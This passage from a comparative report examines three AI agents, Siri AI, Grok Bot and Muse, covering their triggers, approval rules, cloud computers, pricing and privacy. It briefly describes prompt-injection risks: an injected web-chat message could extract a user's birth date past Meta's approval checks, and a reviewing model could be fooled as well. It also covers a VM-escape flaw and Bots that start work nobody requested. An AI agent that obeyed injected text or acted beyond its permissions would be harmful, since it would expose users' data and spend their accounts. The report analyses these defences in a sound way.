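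These reviews are good evidence that Siri AI is useful and much better than the old Siri. But they give no success rate to compare with Walker's 2025 figures, and the reviewers mostly chose their own tasks. Viticci said he could not give up OpenAI's Codex or Hermes Agent, another agent he uses, because Siri AI lacked an "agent mode". Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) had made the same criticism the day after the announcement, saying that Apple's rivals had "already moved on to agents".

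### The new app controls in iOS 27.3

On November 3, Apple released the first developer beta of iOS 27.3 and removed the restriction to schemas. In what Apple calls the Siri AI Developer Preview, Siri can use any action that a developer declares through App Intents. Apple's examples are checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. Siri can also find any entity that an app has put into the semantic index, including kinds that fit no schema. Developers still have to update their intents and connect them to Siri.

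Apple also added skills, which are sets of written instructions that tell Siri how to combine several actions. A skill can specify which intent to use for each step and in what order, how to choose between similar items, and what not to do. One of Apple's examples is a request to send "my favorite sneakers" to the user's partner in a messaging app. Siri has to find the sneakers the user marked as favorites in a shopping app, work out who the partner is, find that person in Contacts and pass the details to the messaging app. No single intent does all of this, and without a skill the model might pick the wrong sneakers or send a picture when the partner needs a link.

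Viticci looked through the beta's code to see how Siri uses these instructions. The part that plans a request, called the "agentic planner" in the code, starts with only the names and short descriptions of the available skills. It loads a skill's full instructions only if the skill seems relevant, which keeps the model's input short when dozens of apps supply skills. Another tool lets the system receive the skill's result or a follow-up question, so Siri can stop to ask which sneakers the user meant. Apple included three of its own skills in the first beta, including one that explains how to select and edit text in Notes.

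Skills bring Siri closer to being an agent, but not an always-on one, because it still starts only when someone asks. Every example Apple gives begins with a request, and according to Viticci, the code describes a loaded skill's instructions as applying to "the current turn", meaning one request and the work that answers it. A skill for checking deliveries could make Siri much better at answering "Where is my washing machine?", but it would not make Siri check with the shop without being asked.

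Users get the new controls for Apple's own apps in December 2026 and for other companies' apps in spring 2027. Levytam (2026) reports in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* that developers can test their custom actions and skills internally now and can submit them to the App Store in spring. A shop's action for checking a delivery therefore cannot reach customers before spring, even if its developer finished it in November.

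Apple's own apps do not have to go through that process, because their controls come with the operating system. Apple said on November 3 that it had "started rolling out" the new abilities in 15 of them:

- for messages and planning: Mail, Messages, Calendar and Reminders
- for notes and files: Notes, Journal, Files, Finder and Preview
- for media and places: Photos, Music, Maps and Weather
- for the web and automation: Safari and Shortcuts

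For example, Siri can then find a coffee shop the user visited last week or archive files that nobody has opened for more than a year. A December date makes sense only for these built-in controls, if Apple releases iOS 27.3 to everyone by then.

AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its summary says that Siri can already handle some tasks in the developer beta. Both accounts can be true if the first controls arrive with iOS 27.3 and more follow in spring, which would fit Apple's statement that the rollout has started. Six Colors, citing Viticci, gives Apple's estimate for the preview as a "few months". Spring is therefore the safer date for the full set of controls, and the only one for apps from other companies.

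### Where Siri AI stops

In the washing machine example, the shop's email about the delay arrives while the user is at the cinema, and Siri AI does nothing during the film. If the user comes home and asks about the delivery, Siri AI can find the email, give the new date and check the calendar. With iOS 27.3 and a shop app that declares the right actions, it might also book the Saturday slot.

That follows from how Apple describes the product, and it agrees with what Viticci found and with Gurman's report that Apple wants Siri to gain these abilities.

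Siri AI has no known way to keep a standing goal, such as "Watch my deliveries," and act on it for months. The Siri app stores conversations, and Apple describes it as a place to revisit them. A user could find the instruction there later, but Siri AI would not have been acting on it in the meantime.

**Starting unprompted.** Every way to start a Siri task in Apple's announcement requires the user to speak, press, swipe, click, type or look. An incoming email can go into the index, where Siri will find it later, but its arrival does not start a new round of planning.

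**Using websites.** Siri AI can look up information on the web and work with the page open on the screen. The June announcement doesn't describe a browser in which Siri could log in to a shop, compare delivery slots and submit a form. The 27.3 beta adds Siri features to Safari, so this limit may be the first to change, but Apple's published examples for that release cover finding and organizing things and actions that apps declare. If a shop has no app, or its app doesn't declare a suitable action, the user still has to visit the website.

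**Working while the phone is idle.** An action that an app has already started may be able to continue after the user puts the phone down, but only within its time limit. A longer job would have to continue elsewhere, but the index and the App Toolbox are on the phone, and Apple has not described a cloud computer that could take over. If the phone is switched off, Siri AI cannot work on it.

Several other features in Apple's software do start by themselves or carry out a task without supervision, and they are easy to mistake for agents.

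| Feature | What starts it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Notify Me in Safari | A change on a page the user chose, such as a lower price | Tells the user |
| Password updates | The user's tap | Replaces a weak or compromised password, where the site is eligible |
| Siri suggestion on Apple Watch | A recent conversation | Offers to continue it |
| Automatic proofreading | The user's typing | Checks the text |
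| Automation in Shortcuts | A time or event the user chose | Runs the actions the user listed |

Notify Me comes closest to pursuing a standing goal. iClarified describes it as watching a web page for changes such as restocks or price drops, and watching a price is a standard example of such a goal. Notify Me has a stored instruction and a trigger, but no planning loop, because it responds to any change only by notifying the user. In OpenAI's television example, the dot goes on to a refund request after finding a lower price, while Notify Me would stop after reporting the price.

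An automation in Shortcuts can do more than send a notice, but the user has to set its steps in advance. For instance, it could forward every email from the shop to a partner, but this would include the receipt and advertisements as well as the news of the delay, unless the user had added a rule to tell them apart.

A user could combine these features to deal with the washing machine delivery. Notify Me could watch the tracking page, if the page allows it, and report the change on Tuesday evening. The user could then open the page, ask Siri whether Friday is free, learn that it is not, and look for another slot. Apple's software would do most of the steps, but the user would have to stop watching the film to get from one step to the next.

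## Grok Bot: SpaceXAI's team of agents for work

SpaceXAI released Grok Bot in beta on August 11, 2026, before either Muse or Dots was available. It is a separate app from the Grok chatbot. The user creates one or more "Bots" and gives each a name and a job. Nearly all the examples in SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), are of office work. A sales Bot updates customer records from call notes and drafts follow-up messages, and an operations Bot processes invoices that arrive in Gmail.

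Grok Bot also depends on Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, which joined the company three days after the launch. Users sign in with a Cursor account. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* describes Grok Bot as part of SpaceX's push to sell to businesses and apparently the first product of the combination. By November the company was calling itself SpaceXSI on its web pages.

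### Plans, prices and devices

At first, only subscribers to three expensive plans could use Grok Bot. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to the company's website, recorded launch-day prices of $200 a month for Cursor Ultra and $120 a seat for the premium team plan. At launch, the app ran on macOS, Windows, Linux and iOS, according to iPhone in Canada's *xAI Debuts ‘Grok Bot’ AI Teammates You Can Give Real Work To* (2026). An Android version has since come out.

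| Date in 2026 | Plans that included Grok Bot |
|---|---|
| August 11 | SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra, Cursor Teams Premium |
| August 21 | Also SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and all Cursor Teams plans |
| Early September | Also enterprise customers |
| By September 28 | Also the basic SuperGrok and Cursor Pro plans |
| November | For new customers, Premium ($30 a month), Super ($100) and Ultra ($200); the older plans keep it |

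SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) announced the August 21 expansion. The enterprise version added controls over access, networks and audits, according to GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026). The November prices come from SpaceXAI's product page, *Meet Grok Bot*.

In *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, Parvez (2026) complained of a "jumble of subscription plans". The usage rules have also changed. In September the company promised that work given to a Bot would not count against a subscriber's Grok or Cursor allowance. On the plans it now sells to new customers, Grok Bot shares a weekly allowance with the Grok apps and Cursor, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions*. Giving a Bot a long job may therefore leave these customers with less for coding later in the week.

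### One computer for all the Bots

Each user gets one cloud computer, which all of their Bots use. The Bots share its files, browser cookies and signed-in accounts, but each has its own screen, so several can use websites at the same time. The product page advertises that "every Bot has its own computer", but SpaceXAI's documentation contradicts this. *Use the computer and apps* is the better guide because it details what the Bots share and warns users about it.

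Sharing makes it easy for one Bot to continue another's work, but it also means a user cannot keep an account from one Bot by assigning it to another. Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, calls this the central fact to remember when setting up the product. If the user signs in to a bank so a finance Bot can download statements, the Bot that sorts newsletters can open the same bank session. SpaceXAI keeps different users' computers separate in hardware.

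A Bot reaches a service through an app connection or the browser. SpaceXAI recommends the connection when there is one, because it is more reliable than clicking through a website, but the browser lets a Bot use sites that have no programming interface. Siri AI depends on the actions a shop's developer has declared, whereas a Bot can open the shop's website, sign in and look for the right button.

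To sign in, a Bot first tries a login the user has saved in Grok Bot's Vault, then a connected password manager such as 1Password, and finally shows the user a form. In each case the software fills in the password without showing it to the model. However, a Bot can see the number and security code of a payment card saved in Vault so that it can type them at checkout, according to SpaceXAI's security guidance.

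The Bot hands its screen to the user when a site requires a passkey, a bank's card check or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software) that the Bot couldn't solve. The user completes the step and tells the Bot to continue. Some sites block visitors from data centers, in which case the user can route the Bot's traffic through a home or office computer. That computer presumably has to stay on, which removes part of the benefit of using a cloud computer.

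### When a Bot asks for approval

SpaceXAI promised at launch that Bots would return to the user only when something needed approval. What needs approval depends on the tool, the risk and the user's rules. The user can tell a Bot to ask before it sends, deletes or buys anything, and a feature called Auto Review checks sensitive actions before they run. SpaceXAI warns that Auto Review is based on a model and should not replace explicit limits. The reviewing model can fall for the same trick or misread the same page as the model it checks.

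Approval requests wait if the user is in a chat with the Bot, but they expire after about 30 minutes if the work started without the user. In the washing machine example, the Bot could find the Saturday slot on Tuesday evening and ask to book it, but the request would expire long before the film ended. The user would presumably have to tell the Bot to try again. The limit suits people at their desks better than people who are out, though there may be a good reason for it, since the slot could be gone by then and a late approval would apply to a page that had changed.

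The rule is stricter for email. Users can give their Bots their own email addresses, and incoming mail can start a routine. Any message a Bot writes during such a routine stays a draft until the user presses Send, and users can't turn this off. To protect against prompt injection, SpaceXAI says, Bots treat incoming mail as information and never as permission to act.

### From a demonstration to a routine

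A user can describe a job to a Bot in words or show the Bot how to do it. The product page gives the example of a weekly report on sign-ups to a website. With the feature called Teach a task, it would go roughly like this:

1. The user opens the Bot's computer, starts a recording and does the job in the browser, choosing the last seven days on the company's dashboard and pressing Export. A recording can last up to ten minutes.
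2. The Bot turns the recording into a draft skill, which describes how to do the job.
3. The user reads the draft, corrects it and tests it on a real report.
4. The user asks the Bot to run the skill every Monday at 9:00, which makes it a routine.
5. On Monday the cloud computer runs the routine, even if the user's laptop is closed, and the result appears in the Bot's chat.

The launch post describes the Bot saving the demonstration directly as a routine, without distinguishing routines from skills. In the documentation, a skill covers how to do something, while a routine assigns the skill to one Bot and sets when it runs. Apple uses "skill" in much the same sense for iOS 27.3, but developers write Apple's skills, which run only when the user makes a request.

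i-SCOOP's *What is Grok Bot* compares this with robotic process automation, office software that repeats a fixed series of steps, and argues that the costly part of automation was always describing the work precisely enough. A recording removes most of that cost. A Bot may also cope with a button that has moved, because a model interprets the page each time.

One demonstration can't cover every case, though. The recording shows what to do when the dashboard works, but the Bot has to guess when a week's figures are missing or absurd. Copes advises running a job once before automating it and asking for a result a person can review. He also recommends ordinary code for jobs that should go the same way every time. In the launch post, by contrast, a sales employee said of a workflow he had demonstrated once that "now I just fully trust it to run forever". He was praising his employer's product,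 and Copes's advice is safer.

### Several Bots and a chief of staff

SpaceXAI's employees often run many Bots at once, including a "chief of staff" that takes instructions from the user and passes work to specialists for the inbox, expenses, recruiting or software bugs. Bots can message each other privately or work together in a group chat. In one of the company's examples, an engineering Bot reproduces a bug, files a ticket and hands the repair to a debugging Bot.

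The company made this arrangement part of the product. According to SpaceXAI's *Create and manage Bots*, users can now have a primary Bot, which coordinates the others and checks in with the user without being asked. A user could ask it how the specialist Bots are doing, and it would message them, collect their answers and report back. The user could also tell it to do this every day.

SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), a design essay dated September 3, explains why Grok Bot uses several Bots. A legal Bot may need the history of a dispute and a finance Bot years of accounts, and putting both into one memory makes it harder to give each job the right information. Each Bot therefore has its own memory and routines, while tools and skills belong to the whole account. Every Bot also receives a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone. The designers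 considered dashboards and assignment boards but decided these would give the user more to manage. They also limited each account to roughly 50 Bots and each group chat to six.

The separation helps a Bot stay on task but does little for privacy, because the Bots still share a computer. It also adds a source of error, since a specialist may correctly carry out the wrong task if the chief of staff misunderstands a request. Copes's list of common failures includes Bots that loop or keep talking.

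### How work starts without a prompt

In the design essay, SpaceXAI presents routines as its way of starting a Bot without a prompt. A routine can start at a set time, every 30 minutes, when a new message appears in a Slack channel, when a test of new code fails, or when another service sends a notice. Another Bot can also start the work. The designers first treated routines as a minor setting, then moved them into the main interface as they became more important.

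A routine with a fixed trigger and fixed instructions is not much different from a scheduled task in ChatGPT Work. Grok Bot goes further when the user states only a goal, because it works out the routine itself. i-SCOOP reports that a reviewer asked a Bot in one sentence to watch an account on X. The Bot set up a routine to check the account in its browser every 30 minutes, though the reviewer had not mentioned a schedule. This report is second-hand, but it fits the company's description of how Bots create routines from a chat.

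SpaceXAI then had to decide how much of this work to show. A Bot's avatar moves differently when the Bot is working, waiting or in need of help, and hovering over it reveals the current action. For the cloud computer there are three levels:

- An icon turns purple while the computer is active.
- A side panel lets the user follow the screen next to the chat.
- A full-screen view lets the user take control and hand it back.

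When a routine has run, the chat shows what it did, so the user can review the result or deal with an exception.

The designers had tried displaying a short description of the current step, but people then wanted to see all the others. User research suggested that they mainly wanted reassurance that the Bot was still on the right track. People also supervised the computer more when it was more prominent on the screen, so SpaceXAI put it in the background. That makes delegation more comfortable, but it also makes mistakes easier to miss. The moving avatar shows that a Bot is busy, but not whether it is doing the right thing. For example, a user couldn't tell from the avatar that the Bot was reading the tracking page for the wrong parcel.

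### Version 1.0

On November 2, the company took Grok Bot out of beta. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) presents three improvements since August.

Colleagues can now share a Bot and work with it in Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls. In a call, the Bot listens, writes in the meeting's chat and follows up afterward. A Team Bot learns from everyone who uses it, but its owner or a manager must approve what it learns for the whole team. It keeps what it remembers about working with each person private to that person, and it must ask before using a colleague's connected accounts.

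Bots can also recognize work that nobody has given them. The announcement says they "offer to take it on", while the product page says they get started before anyone asks. In the product page's example, a sales Bot writes at 8:02 a.m. that four customers' contracts renew next month, and that it has already looked up how much each one uses the product and drafted proposals. The two descriptions are compatible if the Bot prepares drafts without permission and a person decides whether to send them. Unrequested work presumably uses up the weekly allowance like any other work, even when nobody wants the drafts.

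SpaceXAI also says that Bots have become faster and more reliable in the browser and better at documents and presentations, and that they need fewer resources for the same task. Browser use matters most for the comparison with Siri, because a Bot uses the browser to reach any service that has no app connection.

### What users found, and whom they trust

Outside reports on Grok Bot are mostly guides and impressions. Copes's guide is the most useful. He thinks the product differs from ordinary chat because it gives work a place to continue, but he warns that a Bot may be unable to sign in to a site or find a file, an app connection may stop working, and users may run out of their usage allowance sooner than expected. He considers it the wrong tool for work that must happen at an exact time. He wrote the guide in August, before version 1.0, and did not measure how often these problems occur.

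The most detailed figures come from the company's own support desk. In a September post, SpaceXAI (2026) says it first limited Grok Bot to internal notes and required a person to approve every change, then relaxed these restrictions as results improved. Support tickets rose by 175% with no new hires, and some tickets cost as little as 20 to 30 cents to resolve. The company says it might otherwise have hired 200 people, a claim nobody can check. The support desk is also a favorable case, because the people who built the product were there to fix it when it went wrong.

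The technology commentator Dare Obasanjo wrote that he faced "a real dilemma" over Grok Bot (quoted in Tsai, *Grok Bot*, 2026). People whose opinions he respects were praising the product, but he refused on principle to use "MechaHitler". The Grok chatbot called itself by that name in July 2025, when it produced antisemitic posts (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025).

Tsai's own objection is that he does not trust xAI or Meta with his data, but Siri AI seems to him not to do very much. He guesses that most people will "throw caution to the wind" to get results.

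In July 2026 a security researcher gave customers a reason to distrust SpaceXAI, reporting that Grok Build, its separate coding tool, was uploading far more of their code than it needed. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads seemed to stop soon afterward, without users installing an update. SpaceXAI replied that it never keeps code from customers with an agreement against data retention, and promised to delete everything users had uploaded up to then. Deletion could not undo the exposure, so developers whose code contained passwords or access keys might still have had to replace them.

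Grok Bot is a different product, and none of these accounts reports a similar fault in it. But users have to trust it more than they would a coding tool. SpaceXAI acknowledges that Grok Bot needs to store data in the cloud and does not support Cursor's strictest older privacy setting. The company says it encrypts the cloud computer and lets users opt out of having their data used for training.

### How fair a yardstick it is for Siri

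SpaceXAI designed Grok Bot for work rather than as a rival to Siri. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* described it as an office product from the start, and the product page now contrasts it with assistants "built for one person", a description that fits Siri. A team can justify $30 or $200 a month if a Bot saves a few hours of paid work. Teams also have repetitive jobs worth recording, and often an administrator who decides which services a Bot may use. Most iPhone owners have no paid hours to save, no such jobs and no administrator, and they expect Siri to come with the phone.

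However, the office examples overlap with private life. The August list of jobs includes a Bot that files refund claims and follows them up, and another that checks a user's paid subscriptions and cancels one only with permission. The same design can follow up a supplier's invoice or a late washing machine delivery. Siri can therefore fairly be compared with Grok Bot, which keeps a goal, starts work by itself and uses websites that offer no programming interface. Siri AI lacks all three abilities, which are also useful outside work.

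The comparison is less fair on personal data, because iOS does not let Grok Bot read the iPhone owner's text messages or operate other apps. Siri AI can search those messages, whereas a Bot would need the user to paste them in. Siri also has to work for people who will never write approval rules, and a failure rate that a sales team tolerates in drafts could be unacceptable in messages to someone's family.

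Grok Bot's lead also does not depend on having better models than Apple could obtain. SpaceXAI chooses a model for each task without telling the user which one, and may use another company's. In October, Elon Musk named Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as one that Grok Bot could call on, according to *Grok Bot* (Rakt, 2026). Apple likewise relies on Google for its hardest requests. Both companies can obtain strong models from a competitor, but by November only SpaceXAI had built routines and a lasting cloud computer around them.

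## Muse: Meta's free agent for consumers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse on September 8, 2026. ABC News reported that only adults in the United States could use it at first, through the Muse app or by messaging it in WhatsApp. Meta offered Muse free for personal tasks such as shopping, travel and bills, which makes it a closer competitor to Siri than Grok Bot, a paid agent that SpaceXAI built for offices.

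Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes an agent for "billions of people" that requires no technical experience to use. Each user has one Muse rather than a team of Bots, and can choose its name, avatar and writing style. At launch it ran on Muse Spark, one of several Meta models that share the agent's name. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newer Muse Wonder models are also meant to help agents with complex tasks.

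### Availability and use

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 8 | Launch in the United States on iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp |
| September 23 | Meta announced Muse Charm, a keychain-size device for talking to Muse without a phone, and said Muse would come to its glasses over the coming months |
| By October 15 | Muse was also available in Canada, and there was an app for the Mac |
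| December 7 | Launch in the European Union |

Meta's European announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), suggests using Muse to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or to find clothes in Milan based on saved Instagram videos. Someone in Berlin can now use Muse, but not Siri AI on an iPhone. This difference does little to settle Apple's complaint about the Digital Markets Act, because Muse is an app and Siri is part of the operating system.

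More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Opening a free account takes little commitment, so weekly use is a better measure. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from the first weeks, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

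The difference of about a million may include people who only opened the app to read what Muse had done. Prompts are an awkward measure of an always-on agent, since someone who asked Muse in September to watch a price might send nothing more for weeks and still get what they wanted. None of these figures shows how many people have given Muse a standing goal.

### From a goal to a finished job

Muse can do little until the user connects some accounts. Meta built connections to email, Instagram, Facebook and other services. Each comes with a skill for using that service well, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Meta's technical account of the agent, written by vice president Sheasha (2026). If a service has a programming interface but no ready-made connection, Muse can write one.

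One user said on social media that Muse had negotiated a lower internet bill, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). The following sequence, based on Meta's descriptions of what Muse can do, illustrates how such a job might go.

1. The user writes, "My internet bill is too high. Get it down."
2. Muse finds the latest bill in the connected mailbox. It also uses what it has kept from earlier conversations, such as a remark that the user works from home and needs a fast connection.
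3. It suggests a plan, which is to find out what other providers charge and then ask the current one to match the best price. The user can correct the plan.
4. Muse opens a browser on its cloud computer, visits the other providers' websites and fills in the address forms that stand between a visitor and a price.
5. It contacts the current provider, by web chat or by calling customer service, and asks for a lower price.
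6. The provider offers $15 less a month in return for a new 12-month contract. Muse asks the user whether to accept.
7. The user says yes. Muse accepts and adds the result to a record of everything it has done.

The job could take days if the provider promises to call back. Meta says Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and returns when something changes or when it needs approval. Sheasha mentions scheduled jobs and sub-agents, which are extra copies of the agent that work on parts of a task at the same time. If the user also asked Muse to keep the bill low, it would have a standing goal and could start again when the discount ran out a year later.

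Muse also makes unprompted suggestions. Meta's examples include turning a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things, but they would first have to notice that a detail was wrong or out of date, such as a restriction a friend no longer has.

### Which steps need approval

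Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program called Sentinel enforces this. Muse can propose an action, but Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers whatever is about to leave the user's machine, and sends the user a request if none does.

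A user can let Muse read mail but not send it, or limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. In the internet bill example, reading the mailbox needs consent only when the user connects it. Muse should not have to ask before comparing prices on public websites. Accepting the new contract commits the user to a year of payments, so it should need approval, as a purchase does. It is less clear whether the phone call should need approval, because Meta's two examples do not cover it and Muse could also commit the user to something by saying something careless to a customer service agent.

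Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving without reading. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them. This is sensible, but it leaves a gap. For example, a user might give Muse standing permission to write to their internet provider. If a message in the provider's web chat contained a prompt injection asking for the user's date of birth, Sentinel might treat the reply as covered by that permission and let it through.

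Meta acknowledges that prompt injection remains unsolved, according to The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*. Sheasha writes that the company assumed the agent may be under attack and designed the system to limit the damage. A second set of models checks the main model's inputs and outputs for injections, among other things.

### Muse Secure VM

Meta gives each user a cloud computer called Muse Secure VM, which it divides in two. One part, which Sheasha calls the runtime cell, contains the agent, the user's working files and the tools that Muse runs. An attacker is most likely to reach this part because it reads web pages and emails from strangers. The security services run outside the cell, where even someone who gained full control inside it would have only an ordinary user's rights.

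The system stores passwords outside the cell and supplies them to websites when needed, without showing them to Muse. Meta says passwords the user types into the browser are also hidden from Muse. For payments, Muse can use Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a card number that works only once. This is safer than Grok Bot's saved cards because a fraudulent shop that tricked Muse into paying could take the price of that purchase but could not charge the card number again.

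"Dedicated computer" slightly overstates what each user gets. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese article, discusses an outside observation of one user's machine, which had two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage. These are not guaranteed specifications, and the browser and the AI model may run elsewhere. The user's files remain, but the same virtual machine does not run all the time. Muse can still be an always-on agent, and the arrangement saves a great deal of hardware, since 10 million such machines running at once would need about 80 million gigabytes of memory.

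Some data has to leave the user's machine because the model may run outside it. Sheasha says Muse sends out "limited data" for the model's work and for telemetry, the technical reports that help engineers monitor a system. The Secure VM keeps users from accessing each other's data and keeps the agent from seeing passwords, but Meta can still access users' data when needed to operate, secure or support the service, according to The Rundown AI.

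Meta promised a version called Muse Confidential VM by the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine, including the conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Muse works while its owner is asleep, so the running machine must be able to use the key without the owner present. The model also has to read a request to answer it, so Meta would need to protect the computers that run the model. Apple addressed this problem with Private Cloud Compute.

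In the weeks before Muse's launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws, at least one of which could have let a user break out of Muse's virtual machine and reach sensitive company databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). The problem reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it. An anonymous source at Meta called some of the fixes "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

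That prediction comes from one person, and security teams are supposed to find flaws before a launch. Koebler notes that such a push is not necessarily unusual. But he also saw an internal post in which Meta executives confirmed that the work began on August 27 and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Meta released Muse less than two weeks after the work began, so some of it probably continued after people had connected their mailboxes. Outside researchers have since found other problems. Meta told Koebler it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

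### Privacy objections and Meta's answers

Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, wrote that he would not trust Meta with this level of access to a person's information because of what he called its problematic history of protecting user data. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a nonprofit that works on Apple device security, advised people not to install Muse. He warned that the access Muse needs could let malware on a user's device "invisibly hijack" their digital life. ABC News reports these objections alongside Zuckerberg's response that Muse cannot read the passwords and card numbers in its secure store, and that a later version will keep Meta out too.

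The answers only partly meet the objections. Jarrow's concern is Meta itself, and hiding passwords from Muse doesn't address that. The Confidential VM might address it once people can use it. Wardle is worried about an attacker who is already on the user's laptop or phone. Muse might not be able to tell that attacker's instructions from the user's. Encrypting the cloud computer would not help, and an approval request might appear on the device the attacker controls.

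Advertising, which brings in most of Meta's money, is the other concern. Meta says Muse does not share users' conversations, or the data in their virtual machines, with its ad systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, points out that until the confidential version ships, this is "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta could change the policy without changing Muse's code. Meta's statement also does not rule out its ad systems getting information another way. If Muse buys a tent from a shop that reports its sales to Meta to measure its ads, as many advertisers do, Meta's ad business may learn about the purchase.

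Meta can use interactions with Muse to train its models unless users opt out. Meta says it sanitizes the interactions first.

Outsiders can check some of these promises much better than others.

| What Meta promises | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something | Yes, by giving it such a job, although a few successes do not show that it always asks |
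| Muse cannot read stored passwords | Partly. Researchers can try to extract one |
| One user's agent cannot reach another's machine | Partly. Researchers can try to break out |
| Conversations and files stay out of the ad systems | No. Any transfer would take place inside Meta |
| Meta does not train on the data of people who opt out | No. Training also takes place inside Meta |
| Meta cannot read a Confidential VM | Only if Meta lets outsiders inspect the software and confirm that its servers run it |

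Meta pays researchers up to $300,000 for finding a way out of the virtual machine and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. Ordinary users can also inspect the machine. eesel AI's *What is Meta Muse?*, a software vendor's guide, quotes a self-described Meta skeptic who could open Muse's system files and read the agent's instructions, and who found Muse easier to understand than Claude or ChatGPT. This access counts in Meta's favor, but the files that explain how the agent works cannot show what Meta does with data after it leaves the machine.

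### How Meta expects to make money

Muse is free up to a usage limit, which Meta measures in "Muse tokens", and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month raise that limit. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users and that subscriptions help cover the cost of computing. Muse has no ads, but Wang said Meta was exploring "commerce opportunities" that could bring in more revenue. The obvious form would be a share of each sale, which Meta was considering at launch but had not introduced.

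Muse seems to need some such income to meet Zuckerberg's forecast. In October he said he expected Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, according to Karissa Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. If one user in 20 paid $20 a month and the rest paid nothing, the average would be $12 a year, well below what Meta already earns from advertising per user of its apps. The difference would have to come from subscribers who pay more or from what Muse buys and sells.

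A commission would give Meta a reason to care where Muse shops. Suppose a user asks for a pair of running shoes that one shop sells for $100, paying Meta nothing, and another sells for $104, paying Meta a 5% commission. Buying from the second shop costs the user $4 more and earns Meta $5.20. The user might have seen both prices by searching the web, but after delegating the search they may see only the pair Muse picked, at a price that looks reasonable. The record of Muse's actions would help only if the user went through it and compared the prices, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

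Meta could reduce the problem by charging every shop the same percentage, which would give it little reason to favor one over another. It would still earn more from a new pair of shoes than from a repair, and more from an expensive pair than a cheap one. It would earn no commission from cancelling subscriptions or lowering a bill, two of the jobs users have praised.

Unprompted suggestions are the most delicate case. A promotional picture accompanying Constantin's article shows a message from Muse: "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" If Meta took a share of that sale, the message would work much like an ad, even though Muse has no ads.

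### What happened when people tried it

Stephen Radochia of Android Authority was pleasantly surprised by Muse after using it for a week. *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (Radochia, 2026) praises how easy it is to start, with no blank page to fill and no need to learn to write prompts, and recommends that people new to AI start with it. Mikah Sargent, who presents a program about AI for the podcast network TWiT, gave his Muse a mix of simple, hard and deliberately odd jobs. TWiT's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026) uses them to show how an agent differs from a chatbot.

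Other tests went less smoothly. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) recounts how a writer handed over email, credit cards, health data and childcare logistics to Muse, and found limits to what it could do. Sheasha admits that when Meta's staff first let the agent work in their inboxes and calendars, it "didn't always work out as planned". He expects Muse to keep making mistakes, but fewer and less harmful ones.

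People have also posted about their successes. Besides the internet bill, ABC News mentions forgotten subscriptions, product returns, automated phone menus and unpaid parking tickets. These posts show that Muse can do such tasks at least once, but not how often it succeeds, because people have less reason to post about failures. As with Siri AI, the reviewers give their impressions and describe tasks they chose, but they don't report a success rate over a fixed set of tasks.

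Muse's clearest failures come from companies that object to agents, not from limits to its intelligence. Amazon denied Muse access to its website, and users posted screenshots of a notice that "unauthorized AI" violates Amazon's conditions of use. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. Muse's great advantage over Siri AI is that it can operate a website without the developer's help, but the website's owner still has to allow it. Siri AI is safer in this respect, because a developer who has declared an action through App Intents is unlikely to ban customers for using it.

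Amazon's refusal also affects the choice of seller, with or without a commission. If Muse cannot check Amazon's prices, it can only find the best offer among shops that allow it access. Meta therefore has a reason to make agreements with shops, which could easily come to include payment.

### Do its showcase tasks need an agent?

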